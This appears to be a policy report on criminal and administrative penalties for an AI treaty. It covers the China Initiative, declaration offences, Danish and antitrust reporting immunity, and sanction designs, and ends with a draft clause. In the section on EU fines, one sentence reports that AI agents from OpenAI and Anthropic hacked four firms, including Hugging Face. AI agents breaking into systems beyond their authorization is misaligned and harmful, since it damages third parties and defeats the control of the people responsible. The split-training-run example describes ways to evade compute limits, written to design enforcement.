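Even a clear law can frighten people who think prosecutors will apply it mainly to them. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese spying and theft of technology, and ended it on 23 February 2022. Yu (2024), in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, reports 148 individual defendants. About two dozen were academic scientists, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

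The department never published a definition of which cases belonged to the initiative. In December 2021, the journalists Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao pieced together a list of 77 cases. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted only about a quarter of them by then. A minority of the cases involved spying or theft of trade secrets. Nearly a third were about "research integrity", which usually meant that an academic had not reported a Chinese job or grant on a form.

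Many of the cases against academics collapsed. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of hiding ties to China in grant applications. They charged him with wire fraud, making a false statement and failing to report a foreign bank account. A court dismissed all the charges on 20 January 2022. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, but by then the university had fired him and he had spent more than a year under house arrest. Feng Tao, of the University of Kansas, was convicted at trial, but the trial judge and an appeals court between them threw out every count.

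Some of the accused were guilty. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his income from China. A Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, received 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets.

The pattern predated the initiative. Gorski and Toomey (2021) describe how the government wrongly accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physics professor in Philadelphia, of wire fraud in 2015 for sharing information about a device called a pocket heater. They argue that prosecutors who lacked evidence of spying often brought lesser charges based on weak theories. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim 2018) used the names of defendants charged under the Economic Espionage Act to infer their ethnicity. The share identified as being of Chinese descent rose from 17% between 1997 and 2009 to 52% afterwards.

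Acquittals are better evidence of bias than a rising share, which could mean that the Chinese government was stealing more. Kim found that about one in five Asian defendants was never proved guilty of spying or any other serious crime, about twice the rate for defendants with Western names. MIT Technology Review reported that Kim also found the department issued press releases about 83% of defendants of Chinese heritage and 51% of those with Western names.

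Scientists who had never been charged changed their plans too. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in a scientific journal in 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Among the 445 who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Of all respondents, 61% had considered leaving the country. The sample was not random, and frightened scientists may have been more willing to respond.

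The team also tracked scientists with Chinese surnames through the addresses on their papers. Departures from the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021 and were 75% higher after the initiative began, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford center on the Chinese economy. Two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to mainland China or Hong Kong. The initiative does not explain the whole increase, because China was also offering money and prestige, and the pandemic disrupted careers everywhere.

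The best-designed study concerns a related campaign. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, asked universities to investigate scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares 35,140 American life scientists who had collaborated with scientists in China to 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After 2018 the first group's output fell by 2.1% relative to the second, and citations of their work fell by about 10%. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic.

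By July 2021 the NIH investigations had involved at least 214 scientists. Even if all of them belonged to the first group, about one in 160 scientists in that group was investigated. Most of the penalties were administrative, such as losing a grant or a job, and criminal cases were rare. So replacing prison with administrative penalties would not prevent a chilling effect if one group of researchers believed the authorities were targeting them.

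A government can announce the end of such a campaign and still continue it. *The China Initiative must end*, an editorial in *Science Advances*, objected that the Justice Department had retired the name while broadening the effort and keeping 2,000 cases open.

### An AI crime based on nationality

On 29 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap chatbot alarmed American investors, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It would ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. Willful violators would face the criminal penalties in American export-control law. CoinGeek reported that these go up to 20 years in prison and that Americans who knowingly used DeepSeek could be at risk.

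A separate part of the bill would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese universities and companies. An individual who broke this rule could be fined up to $1 million, and would lose any federal grants and be barred from new ones for five years. The bill would also make the offence grounds for deporting foreign residents. A Chinese-born professor with a green card could therefore be deported for writing a paper with a former colleague in Shanghai.

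The bill applies regardless of how powerful or dangerous an AI system is. Its definition of AI includes any software that "uses computation as whole or part of a system to determine outcomes", which would cover a spreadsheet. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that the bill could be stretched to cover people who publish papers online knowing that readers in China will download them. The bill would also obstruct an AI treaty by criminalizing some of the work that Americans and Chinese would have to do together to develop inspection and testing methods.

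The American Institute of Physics lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. Like the Sanders bill, it will lapse with the current Congress. One senator's proposal is weak evidence of what Congress would pass, and the bill was not written to implement a treaty. Even so, legislators implementing an AI treaty would write its criminal provisions in the same political climate.

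### How governments could misuse the treaty

Under a prosecute-or-extradite duty, each state party would have to arrest foreign suspects. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Vancouver airport because the United States wanted to try her for misleading a bank about business in Iran. President Trump told Reuters that he would intervene in the case if it helped him get a trade deal. China detained two Canadians nine days after the arrest and released them in September 2021, within hours of Meng's release.

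If an American prosecutor accused the head of a Chinese laboratory of a banned training run, France or Singapore could be in the position Canada was in when it arrested the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at Washington's request in 2018. Even if the charge were made in good faith, China would have little reason to believe it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States, partly in case Washington used them as bargaining chips. The threat of arrest abroad might deter people from joining a secret state program, but it could also keep honest researchers away from the conferences where American and Chinese specialists meet.

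Governments could also protect their own companies, as some have done in foreign bribery cases. Britain dropped an investigation into the arms manufacturer BAE's Saudi contracts in 2006 after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop sharing intelligence, even though the OECD's bribery convention forbids prosecutors to consider relations with other states. Under an AI treaty, a government could spare its leading laboratory and charge only foreigners and small companies.

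The risk that governments would use such laws against political opponents depends mostly on how the crime is defined. In September 2001 the UN Security Council required every state to make financing terrorism a serious crime, but did not define terrorism. UN human-rights experts have since complained that some governments use their terrorism laws against journalists and critics. In 2017 a Turkish court sentenced a teacher, Yüksel Yalçınkaya, to more than six years in prison for belonging to an armed terrorist organization, mainly because it found that he had used an encrypted messaging app. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that his conviction violated the ban on punishing people for acts they could not have foreseen were crimes. About 8,500 similar applications were pending before the court.

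A government that censors the internet could take the words "circumvent" and "subvert" from the British draft's definition of superintelligence, add its own idea of national security, and apply them to software that helps people reach blocked websites. A compute limit would be much harder to abuse this way, because dissidents do not have thousands of AI chips. The government would have to fabricate evidence, and foreign inspectors who knew where the chips were could contradict it.

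### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Defining the offence narrowly is the most obvious safeguard, and the evidence moderately supports it. American biologists kept working when the law listed the pathogens it covered, while security researchers abandoned projects under anti-hacking laws with unclear limits. The two groups also differed in funding, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Most of the scientists who avoided federal grants in Xie and colleagues' survey were afraid of the paperwork, and a narrow ban on training would do little for people with that fear.

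Supporters of criminal penalties also point to the knowledge requirement, which is worth having because it prevents wrongful convictions. Hu's judge acquitted him because prosecutors had not shown that he intended to defraud anyone. But the requirement did not prevent his arrest or save his job, and a researcher deciding whether to start a project will consider those risks too. There is little sign that the requirement keeps criminal penalties from deterring legitimate research.

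Advance rulings could deal with the uncertainty. A researcher would describe a project to the regulator and receive a written answer that prosecutors had to respect. In the permission experiment by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, companies did not have to reply, and the people with the least protection heard nothing. Those companies had their own products to protect, so a public regulator would probably do better, but it would still need a deadline for replying.

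Laboratories may not often ask a regulator whether planned work is legal, even if it must answer by a deadline. American companies can ask the Justice Department whether a planned deal would break the foreign bribery law, and it must reply within 30 days of a complete request. It has published only a few dozen of these opinions since 1980, probably because asking draws attention to the deal. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by answering anonymous questions and publishing the answers for other laboratories to use.

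Limiting who can bring charges is the easiest safeguard to add to a statute. In England and Wales anyone can start a criminal prosecution unless a law restricts that right, and ControlAI's draft does not restrict it. A rival company could try to prosecute a university researcher for an offence that carries a life sentence, although the Director of Public Prosecutions could take over the case and stop it. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires the Attorney General's consent to prosecute its main offence. The Attorney General is a government minister, though, so requiring the director's consent would be a better choice for AI.

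Central approval in the style of the Justice Department's 2022 policy would prevent some weak cases, but nobody has measured its effect on researchers' decisions. Professional prosecutors and independent courts are also limited safeguards. The United States has both, and its courts eventually corrected many of the worst China Initiative cases, but scientists still left. In countries without independent courts, a treaty clause promising independent prosecutors would be very hard to enforce.

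To protect suspects abroad, an AI treaty could copy a clause from the 1997 convention on terrorist bombings. It lets a state refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish the person for their nationality, religion or political opinion. Courts do refuse on such grounds. In 2003 a London judge declined to send the Chechen politician Akhmed Zakayev to Russia, partly because he considered the prosecution politically motivated. The clause protects people only where judges are free to use it, so a researcher who feared a political charge would have to think carefully about where to travel.

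Reporting cases to the treaty body has the least direct evidence behind it, but it would take little effort. Each state party could report every investigation and charge, including dropped cases, with the suspect's nationality, employer and the outcome. Journalists had to piece together the China Initiative's cases because the Justice Department did not publish a full list, and the nationality pattern became clear only after three years of prosecutions. Annual reports would have revealed it much sooner. The OECD's experience with bribery suggests that publicity embarrasses a government without forcing it to change. Still, other states could use the figures to justify refusing extradition to a country that charged only researchers from rival countries.

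## Should evading or falsifying declarations be a crime, and would people still report?

Lying to inspectors is easier to define and prove as a crime than prohibited development. If a company has 20,000 AI chips and its chief executive signs a declaration for 8,000, a prosecutor needs the declaration, the invoices and evidence that the executive had seen them, but doesn't need an expert to tell the jury what the chips could have produced.

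A false declaration also hinders inspectors more than almost anything else a company could do. They can't search every warehouse, so they start with what companies and governments have declared and look for evidence that contradicts it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. International inspectors took samples that indicated several operations, and the contradiction set off a crisis even though nobody had found a bomb.

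The offence would still need careful wording. Training compute is partly an estimate, and a developer who declares 7 × 10^23 FLOP but used 7.3 × 10^23 has probably miscounted. Requiring proof that the accused knew the figure was false would avoid punishing such mistakes. The offence should also cover misleading statements, because a company that splits one run among three subsidiaries can file three declarations that are each literally true.

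### What the British draft punishes

Section 19 of ControlAI's draft makes it a crime to give false or misleading information, or to destroy, alter or conceal required information, with the intention of hiding something relevant to enforcement. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both.

The section applies only to information that sections 12 and 13 require. Section 12 covers suppliers of computing power. Those that the Home Secretary designates must keep a register of customers and file regular returns on their total capacity and largest users. Section 13 lets ministers prescribe precautions for developers, which could include some paperwork, but nothing in the draft obliges a developer to declare a training run. Britain would have to add that duty to implement a treaty based on declared runs. A developer who lied to a visiting inspector would probably commit the separate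 offence of failing to comply with the inspector's demands, which also carries up to two years in prison.

A supplier that files nothing faces only a civil penalty under section 21. Prosecutors could argue that a deliberately silent supplier had "concealed" its figures, but they would have to prove intent. Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* is stricter. It lets ministers demand information they need for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A person who ignores the Act's information regulations without a reasonable excuse commits a crime punishable by a fine, and knowingly making a false statement is a further offence.

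An executive who is guilty of building a banned system already faces a life sentence, so the two-year sentence for a false declaration gives them little extra reason not to lie. It matters more to people who had no part in the run, such as an account manager at a cloud company whose customer asks for a smaller number on the declaration. The offence also gives prosecutors a charge they can prove when they suspect a banned run but can't show what the model could do.

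### Making an executive sign

In 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that its financial filings are accurate and to vouch for the internal controls behind them. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* explains that Section 906 requires another certificate and sets criminal penalties for knowing or willful violations. The maximum is 20 years in prison, according to World Of Taxonomy's *Sec 906*.

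The Justice Department believed it could also prosecute executives who failed to certify at all. Biden (2003) put the department's letter saying so on the Senate record in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*. An AI declaration law could take the same approach and so avoid the British draft's milder treatment of failure to declare.

Prosecutors have had limited success with these certificates. Their best-known case was against Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth. Several of its financial executives had pleaded guilty, but an Alabama jury acquitted Scrushy of every charge, as The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* reported. The jury must be convinced that the executive knew the accounts were false, which a signature alone doesn't prove. A federal task force on corporate fraud later reported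 that only three of the chief financial officers it had convicted were guilty of directly violating Sarbanes-Oxley.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring civil cases over false certificates, but it has rarely made false certification its main charge. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), a summary of research by Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg, counts fewer than two dozen such actions against executives from 2020 to 2024. The SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in 2023. In more than 20 years, it has apparently brought one case for knowing misconduct based on the certificate alone, and none for negligence. Most of the executives it accused ran small companies. Steinberg and Steinberg call this pattern a deliberate policy choice.

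Few cases could also mean that executives have become more careful. A more visible change is that finance chiefs now commonly ask divisional managers to sign for their own figures before signing themselves. An AI company could likewise have the data-center manager sign for the chips, each team leader for a run's compute and the chief executive for the total. If the total proved false, investigators could trace where the number had changed. Being able to trace false figures is a better reason to require certificates than the prospect of many convictions.

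*Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* argues for punishing reckless certification too. For AI, this would cover a chief executive who signed a declaration without looking at the logs. But an executive who discovered an error after signing would then have more to fear from admitting it.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Aviation regulators have long dealt with people who are afraid to admit mistakes. In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports. The next year it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to the Civil Aviation Administration Denmark (2007). Danish air traffic controllers also failed to report planes that had passed too close together, because they feared punishment for their part in it.

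The Danish parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), the new law requires pilots, controllers and mechanics to report incidents, and they can be fined if they don't. In return, nobody may prosecute or discipline them over an incident they report within 72 hours, and anyone who leaks a reporter's name commits an offence. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

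In the new system's first year, Danish air traffic control received 980 reports, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation-safety group. The increase is partly due to the system also collecting minor events that controllers had not previously reported. Reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer than the rules allow, are a fairer comparison, and they rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented.

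Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time as it removed the punishment, and its air traffic service set up a department to investigate and respond to each report, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase came from immunity alone. A Dutch case gives some idea of the effect of prosecution by itself. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam abandoned their take-off when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly at fault but did not punish them. Reports then fell by 50%, according to the journalist Julian Moxon. FlightGlobal cites the Dutch air traffic agency for the effect on reporting.

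Air traffic controllers gain nothing from a near miss, but an AI company could gain a great deal from exceeding a training limit. Danish-style immunity would encourage cheating if a company could exceed the limit on purpose, report it within 72 hours and keep the better model. The immunity should therefore protect individuals from prosecution, but the company should lose the model. The immunity should not cover deliberate overshoots, just as Denmark's does not cover sabotage.

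### The race to confess

Antitrust authorities offer immunity to people who broke the law on purpose. Price-fixing has carried prison terms of up to three years or more in the United States since 1974, and the Justice Department has had a leniency program since 1978. For years it attracted about one application a year. Hammond (2002), in *Status Report*, describes three changes that the department made in August 1993:

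- A company that confesses before any investigation has begun gets immunity automatically.
- A company can still qualify after an investigation has started.
- All officers, directors and employees who cooperate are safe from prosecution.

Applications to the US Justice Department's leniency program for antitrust crimes rose to more than one a month. Only the first company to qualify gets immunity, and companies sometimes called less than one business day after a rival had taken that place. In the graphite electrodes cartel, the successful applicant paid no criminal fine, while the next three companies to cooperate or plead guilty paid $32.5 million, $110 million and $135 million. The department added a leniency policy for individuals in 1994, according to Hammond and Barnett (2008), in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program*.

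Hammond was a senior official in the department and had a strong incentive to praise the program. But Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied 20 years of American cases and also found a pattern consistent with better detection and more deterrence. In laboratory experiments, leniency generally leads to fewer cartels, although in some of them the cartels that still form charge higher prices.

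Before 1993, prison was already a possibility, but hardly anyone confessed. The revision made the reward for confessing predictable and extended it to the people inside the company. For AI, this suggests that criminal penalties and reporting can support each other.

The effect may not last. Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023). They have partly recovered since, but annual changes published by the OECD, which exclude the United States, imply that applications in 2024 were still about 37% below their 2015 level. One possible reason for the decline is that customers can sue a company that has confessed. The OECD also suggests that criminal penalties may push individuals to confess but may also make cartels hide more carefully.

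Each company in a cartel knows that another might confess first, but a banned training run may involve only one company. Any race to confess would then have to be between individuals, or between the developer and its cloud provider, so leniency for people matters more in AI than leniency for companies. In May 2025 the Justice Department announced rewards for antitrust informants. The first payment, announced in early 2026, was $1 million, about 30% of the $3.28 million fine in that case, and an official described a "frenzy" of new reports, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026).

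The person who planned the offence should not receive immunity. The US Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy*, since replaced by a newer version, excluded any company that had clearly led or started the cartel. An AI law could likewise exclude the executive who ordered the prohibited run.

### Can a state force people to incriminate themselves?

Ernest Saunders was chief executive of the brewer Guinness during a takeover in 1986. Government inspectors later investigated whether the company had illegally propped up its share price, and the law required Saunders to answer their questions or risk up to two years in prison for contempt. Over three days, prosecutors read parts of the interviews to a jury, which convicted him.

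In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held by sixteen votes to four that using the answers in this way had made the trial unfair. It rejected the argument that complex corporate fraud justified an exception. But it said the right to silence does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents that police seize under a warrant. According to Hansard (1997), the British government took the judgment to limit the use of such answers in court, not the power to demand them.

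In *Allen v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the British tax authorities had ordered Allen to list his assets, and he left some out. He argued that the demand violated his right not to incriminate himself. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, because a state may compel people to declare their finances and the false declaration "was the offence itself".

A European state could therefore oblige AI companies to declare their chips and training runs, and could prosecute anyone who lied. But if an executive truthfully declared an earlier banned run because the law required it, prosecutors probably could not use the declaration to convict that executive of the run, and would have to rely on logs, invoices and electricity bills. In the United States, companies have no right against self-incrimination, but individuals can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them unless prosecutors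 grant them immunity.

ControlAI's draft would let inspectors require explanations on pain of up to two years in prison, and sections 12 and 37 would allow officials to use what they learn in prosecutions, with no exception for compelled answers. British judges would probably exclude such answers from the trial of the person who gave them, but an engineer facing an inspector is unlikely to know that. British law already contains suitable wording. The clause in Better Regulation's *22C. Statements* bars prosecutors from using a compelled statement against the speaker, except in cases such as perjury. *Article IX* of MIRI's draft treaty would let the international agency interview researchers, but it has no rule on whether their answers could be passed to a prosecutor.

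### Would the British bill protect people who report?

Section 23 of ControlAI's draft requires the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution does not stop people from reporting accidents. To be protected, a person must show that they took prescribed measures to avoid an offence. Denmark protects an air traffic controller who made an ordinary careless mistake, but under the British scheme an engineer who skipped a prescribed check could lose protection, even though a regulator would want to hear about skipped checks.

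The same section allows "reduction of liability" for someone who helps the authorities investigate another person's offence before coming under investigation themselves. The draft doesn't specify how large the reduction must be. If the maximum sentence is life, a lawyer couldn't tell a client whether to expect no charge or ten years in prison. The scheme therefore lacks the certainty that the American program gained in 1993.

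Section 24 would create a whistleblowing scheme with secure, anonymous channels to British law enforcement and criminal penalties for retaliation. It grants immunity from prosecution "under this Part" to those who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. Read literally, that immunity covers the offences in Part 4, concealment and obstruction, which can bring a two-year sentence. An engineer who reported a banned run could still be prosecuted under Parts 2 and 3, which contain the offences that carry life.

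A court might interpret the immunity more broadly, because the rule that makes individuals liable for offences they contribute to is also in Part 4, and the section's stated purpose is to remove the fear of prosecution. But few people would risk their freedom on that argument, and replacing "this Part" with "this Act" would settle the question.

The offences would come into force three months after the bill became law, but ministers would have six months to write the reporting rules, so for up to three months people could face prosecution with no scheme to protect them. Anonymous reporters would also need a way to claim immunity later, such as a reference number that only they and the receiving office knew.

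Under MIRI's Article IX, researchers who accidentally make a restricted discovery would report it through a secure system to a domestic agency, which would also impose the penalties. GAIN Working Group E advises separating the office that collects reports from the one that punishes people. An AI regulator could do this fairly cheaply by giving the reporting office its own staff and forbidding it to pass on names.

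### An engineer finds that a run passed the limit

Suppose the law bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a company declares a run of 9 × 10^23. With 2,000 H100 chips, this should take a little over five days. But an engineer's script for restarting the run after a crash has a fault, and the chips keep running for a whole week. On Monday the engineer sees in the logs that the run used about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company must file its final figure on Friday, and the engineer's manager suggests repeating the figure the company declared.

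If the ban covers only people who knew a run was illegal, the engineer has committed no crime so far. If it also covers recklessness, prosecutors could use the faulty script as evidence. Either way, the engineer now knows the true figure, and anyone who knowingly helps file the old figure on Friday risks a charge of falsifying a declaration.

Under a criminal law that doesn't protect people who report, the engineer should speak first to a personal lawyer, since the company's lawyers act for the company. Prosecutors could use a voluntary report to the authorities in full at trial, because the Saunders rule protects only people the state compels to answer. The lawyer would probably advise the engineer to send the correct figure to the company's legal department in writing, refuse to work on the false report, and not approach the authorities without a promise from prosecutors. The company could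 still file the false figure, and the inspectors might never hear about it.

Under a leniency rule modeled on the Danish law, the engineer would have until Thursday morning to report the overshoot without being prosecuted for it. The engineer should still see a lawyer first, but could then tell the company's compliance office and the regulator's reporting office on the same day. An engineer at a government laboratory would need to report to the treaty's inspectorate instead.

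The table gives invented odds for the engineer's choice under each law.

| | Chance that the authorities find out if the engineer stays silent | Chance of a charge after silence | Chance of a charge after reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare criminal law | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Criminal law with leniency | 40% | 20% | 1% |

The table assumes that prosecutors charge the engineer in half the cases they discover. Leniency makes reporting safer, but it also adds to the risk of staying silent, because colleagues who can read the same logs have a reason to report first. The manager would also have to consider that those colleagues might report, and would have until Friday to correct the figure.

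## What could the treaty require instead, and how could a clause be written?

An engineer who finds an oversized training run considers the penalties in national law. A treaty could leave those penalties to each state or prescribe them in detail. The table sets out four designs, from least to most demanding.

| Design | What each state party must do | Step on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| A. Open choice | Impose "effective penalties" of whatever type it prefers | 2 |
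| B. Administrative sanctions | Fine companies, withdraw licences, cut off chips and cloud computing, and bar executives from running AI companies | 2, with the sanctions named |
| C. Narrow crime | Prosecute people who knowingly train above a stated limit or file false declarations | 3 |
| D. Broad crime | Also prosecute reckless violations and its own nationals' conduct abroad, and prosecute or extradite suspects | 3 to 5 |

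### Leaving the penalty to each state

MIRI's Article IX lets each government choose whether to adopt prison terms, so it requires little of a government that is unsure about them.

The European Union has tried loose wording of this kind. In 2008 it told member states to punish serious environmental offences with "effective, proportionate and dissuasive criminal penalties" and gave no figures. When the European Commission reviewed the law in 2020, it found few convictions and low sentences. The 2024 replacement specifies how high the maximum penalties in national law must be. For the worst offences, the maximum must be at least ten years in prison for individuals, and a fine of at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million for companies.

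The AI Act leaves much of its enforcement to national authorities, and many governments have been slow to set them up. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had named their contact point to the Commission, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report that cites a European Parliament briefing. An AI treaty would probably do worse, because the Commission can take a member state to court for ignoring EU law, and treaties are usually harder to enforce. Pearce, who recommends the AI Act's fines as a model for a treaty, concedes that enforcement within the EU is often an exception to this weakness.

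### Fines under current AI laws

The EU chose central enforcement for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that this avoids the fragmentation that slowed the EU's privacy law, which 27 national authorities enforce with uneven budgets and zeal.

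The AI Office has not yet fined a model provider. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. It is now considering cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked four firms, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). These would be the first formal cases under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the decision to open them may slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

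Fines could then take a long time to impose. Lawfare calls the EU's Digital Services Act the closest precedent. The Commission opened its first formal case under the act, against the social network X, in December 2023, and fined the company €120 million two years later.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers the hacking incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before its release. A treaty that copied the Act's fines would have to drop that exemption, since a banned training run might never lead to a product.

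Three American states rely on transparency rules and modest civil penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws forbids a training run because of its size.

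Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in Congress on 24 September with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). The EU AI Act's highest fines, up to 7% of turnover, apply to a short list of prohibited uses of AI (Bureau of AI, *EU AI Act Fines*). The table applies these maximums to a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion.

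| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses | The higher of €35 million and 7% of turnover | $1.4 billion |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover | $600 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | $91 million for one violation lasting a year |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million to $3 million |
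| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |

The company takes in as much as California's maximum penalty every 26 minutes. That penalty may be enough to make a developer publish a document, but drafters should not expect it to stop a valuable training run.

### Chips, licences and directors

Cutting off a company's chip supply can hurt it much faster than a fine or a criminal trial. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, after finding that it had lied about disciplining employees involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE said it had stopped its main operations. It then agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board, and the department lifted the ban in July. But President Trump had intervened on ZTE's behalf during trade talks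 with China, and a government could bargain away an AI sanction in the same way.

MIRI's draft already contains most of the provisions such a sanction would need. Under it, no state may sell or transfer AI chips without authorization from the coalition's technical body, which normally approves transfers between members. The treaty could make refusal the default for a company that broke the limit. Chips the company already owned would keep running, so a regulator would also need the power to order the company to stop using them, as in section 26 of ControlAI's draft.

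Executives can also lose the right to run a company. British courts can disqualify a director for up to 15 years, but the ban does not stop the person from running a company in another country. An AI treaty could oblige every member to honor the others' bans. Five development banks, including the World Bank, have had a similar arrangement for corruption since 2010. If one excludes a company or an individual from its contracts for more than a year, the others generally do too.

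Administrative sanctions have the least effect on people who have no company to lose. For these people, Scher and colleagues suggest pay as well as punishment, citing the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. An AI treaty would put many specialists out of work at once, and a salary from a member state is a simple way to make job offers from outside the treaty less tempting.

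### One split training run under each design

Suppose a laboratory in Norway wants to train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit in MIRI's draft. It declares three separate runs of 10^24 FLOP each, exactly at the limit, which forbids only larger runs. In fact, the second and third runs each start from the weights the previous run produced. On 20,000 H100 chips, the whole project takes about 42 hours.

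Three months later an inspector compares the files and finds that the starting weights of the second run match the final weights of the first. By then the chief executive, a Canadian citizen who planned the split, has moved to Singapore. The laboratory's turnover is €2 billion. Assume that all three countries have joined the treaty and that fines are 3% of turnover under open choice and 7% under administrative sanctions.

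| Design | The company | The chief executive | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open choice | €60 million fine | Nothing, if Norway punishes only companies | Norway |
| Administrative sanctions | €140 million fine, no licence, no new chips, no cloud computing | Barred from running an AI company in all three countries | Norway, with Canada and Singapore enforcing the bar |
| Narrow crime | Criminal or administrative fine | Charged with the run and the false declarations, but tried only on returning or if Singapore agrees to extradite | Norway |
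| Broad crime | Criminal or administrative fine | Tried in Norway, Singapore or possibly Canada | Norway, or Singapore if it does not extradite |

Under open choice, the result depends on what Norway enacted. If Norway had chosen prison but Singapore had chosen fines, the rule of double criminality would normally prevent extradition. Administrative sanctions harm the laboratory more than a fine alone would, and they also affect the chief executive wherever other members enforce the bar. The chief executive could still live comfortably in Singapore and advise other companies.

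The narrow crime solves double criminality, since both countries must punish the same act, but it does not oblige Singapore to hand anyone over. Countries often extradite only where a treaty or similar arrangement allows it, and if Norway and Singapore had none, the warrant could go unused. Under the broad crime, the AI treaty could serve as the extradition arrangement, and Singapore would have to open its own case if it refused to extradite.

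Nationality jurisdiction adds little here. Norway can prosecute because the run took place there, so Canada would matter in this case only if Norway and Singapore both failed to act. Canadian law would become important if the chief executive moved to a country outside the treaty and started a new project, but even then Canada would have to wait for the executive to visit. MIRI's draft would deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would probably do more to stop that project.

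The head of training who ordered the team to load the old weights knew that the three runs were a single run, and would face charges under the narrow crime if the law covers people who direct a run. An engineer who restarted crashed machines probably did not know this. If a cloud company hosted the runs, it saw three jobs that matched three declarations.

### Wording the narrow crime

A clause for the narrow crime could read as follows.

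> 1. Each state party shall make it a crime under its law for a person:
>
>    (a) to order, authorize or direct a training run that the person knows will exceed the limit in Annex 1, without written permission from the competent authority; or
>
>    (b) to file a declaration under this treaty, or have another person file it, knowing that it is false or misleading on a point relevant to enforcement.
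>
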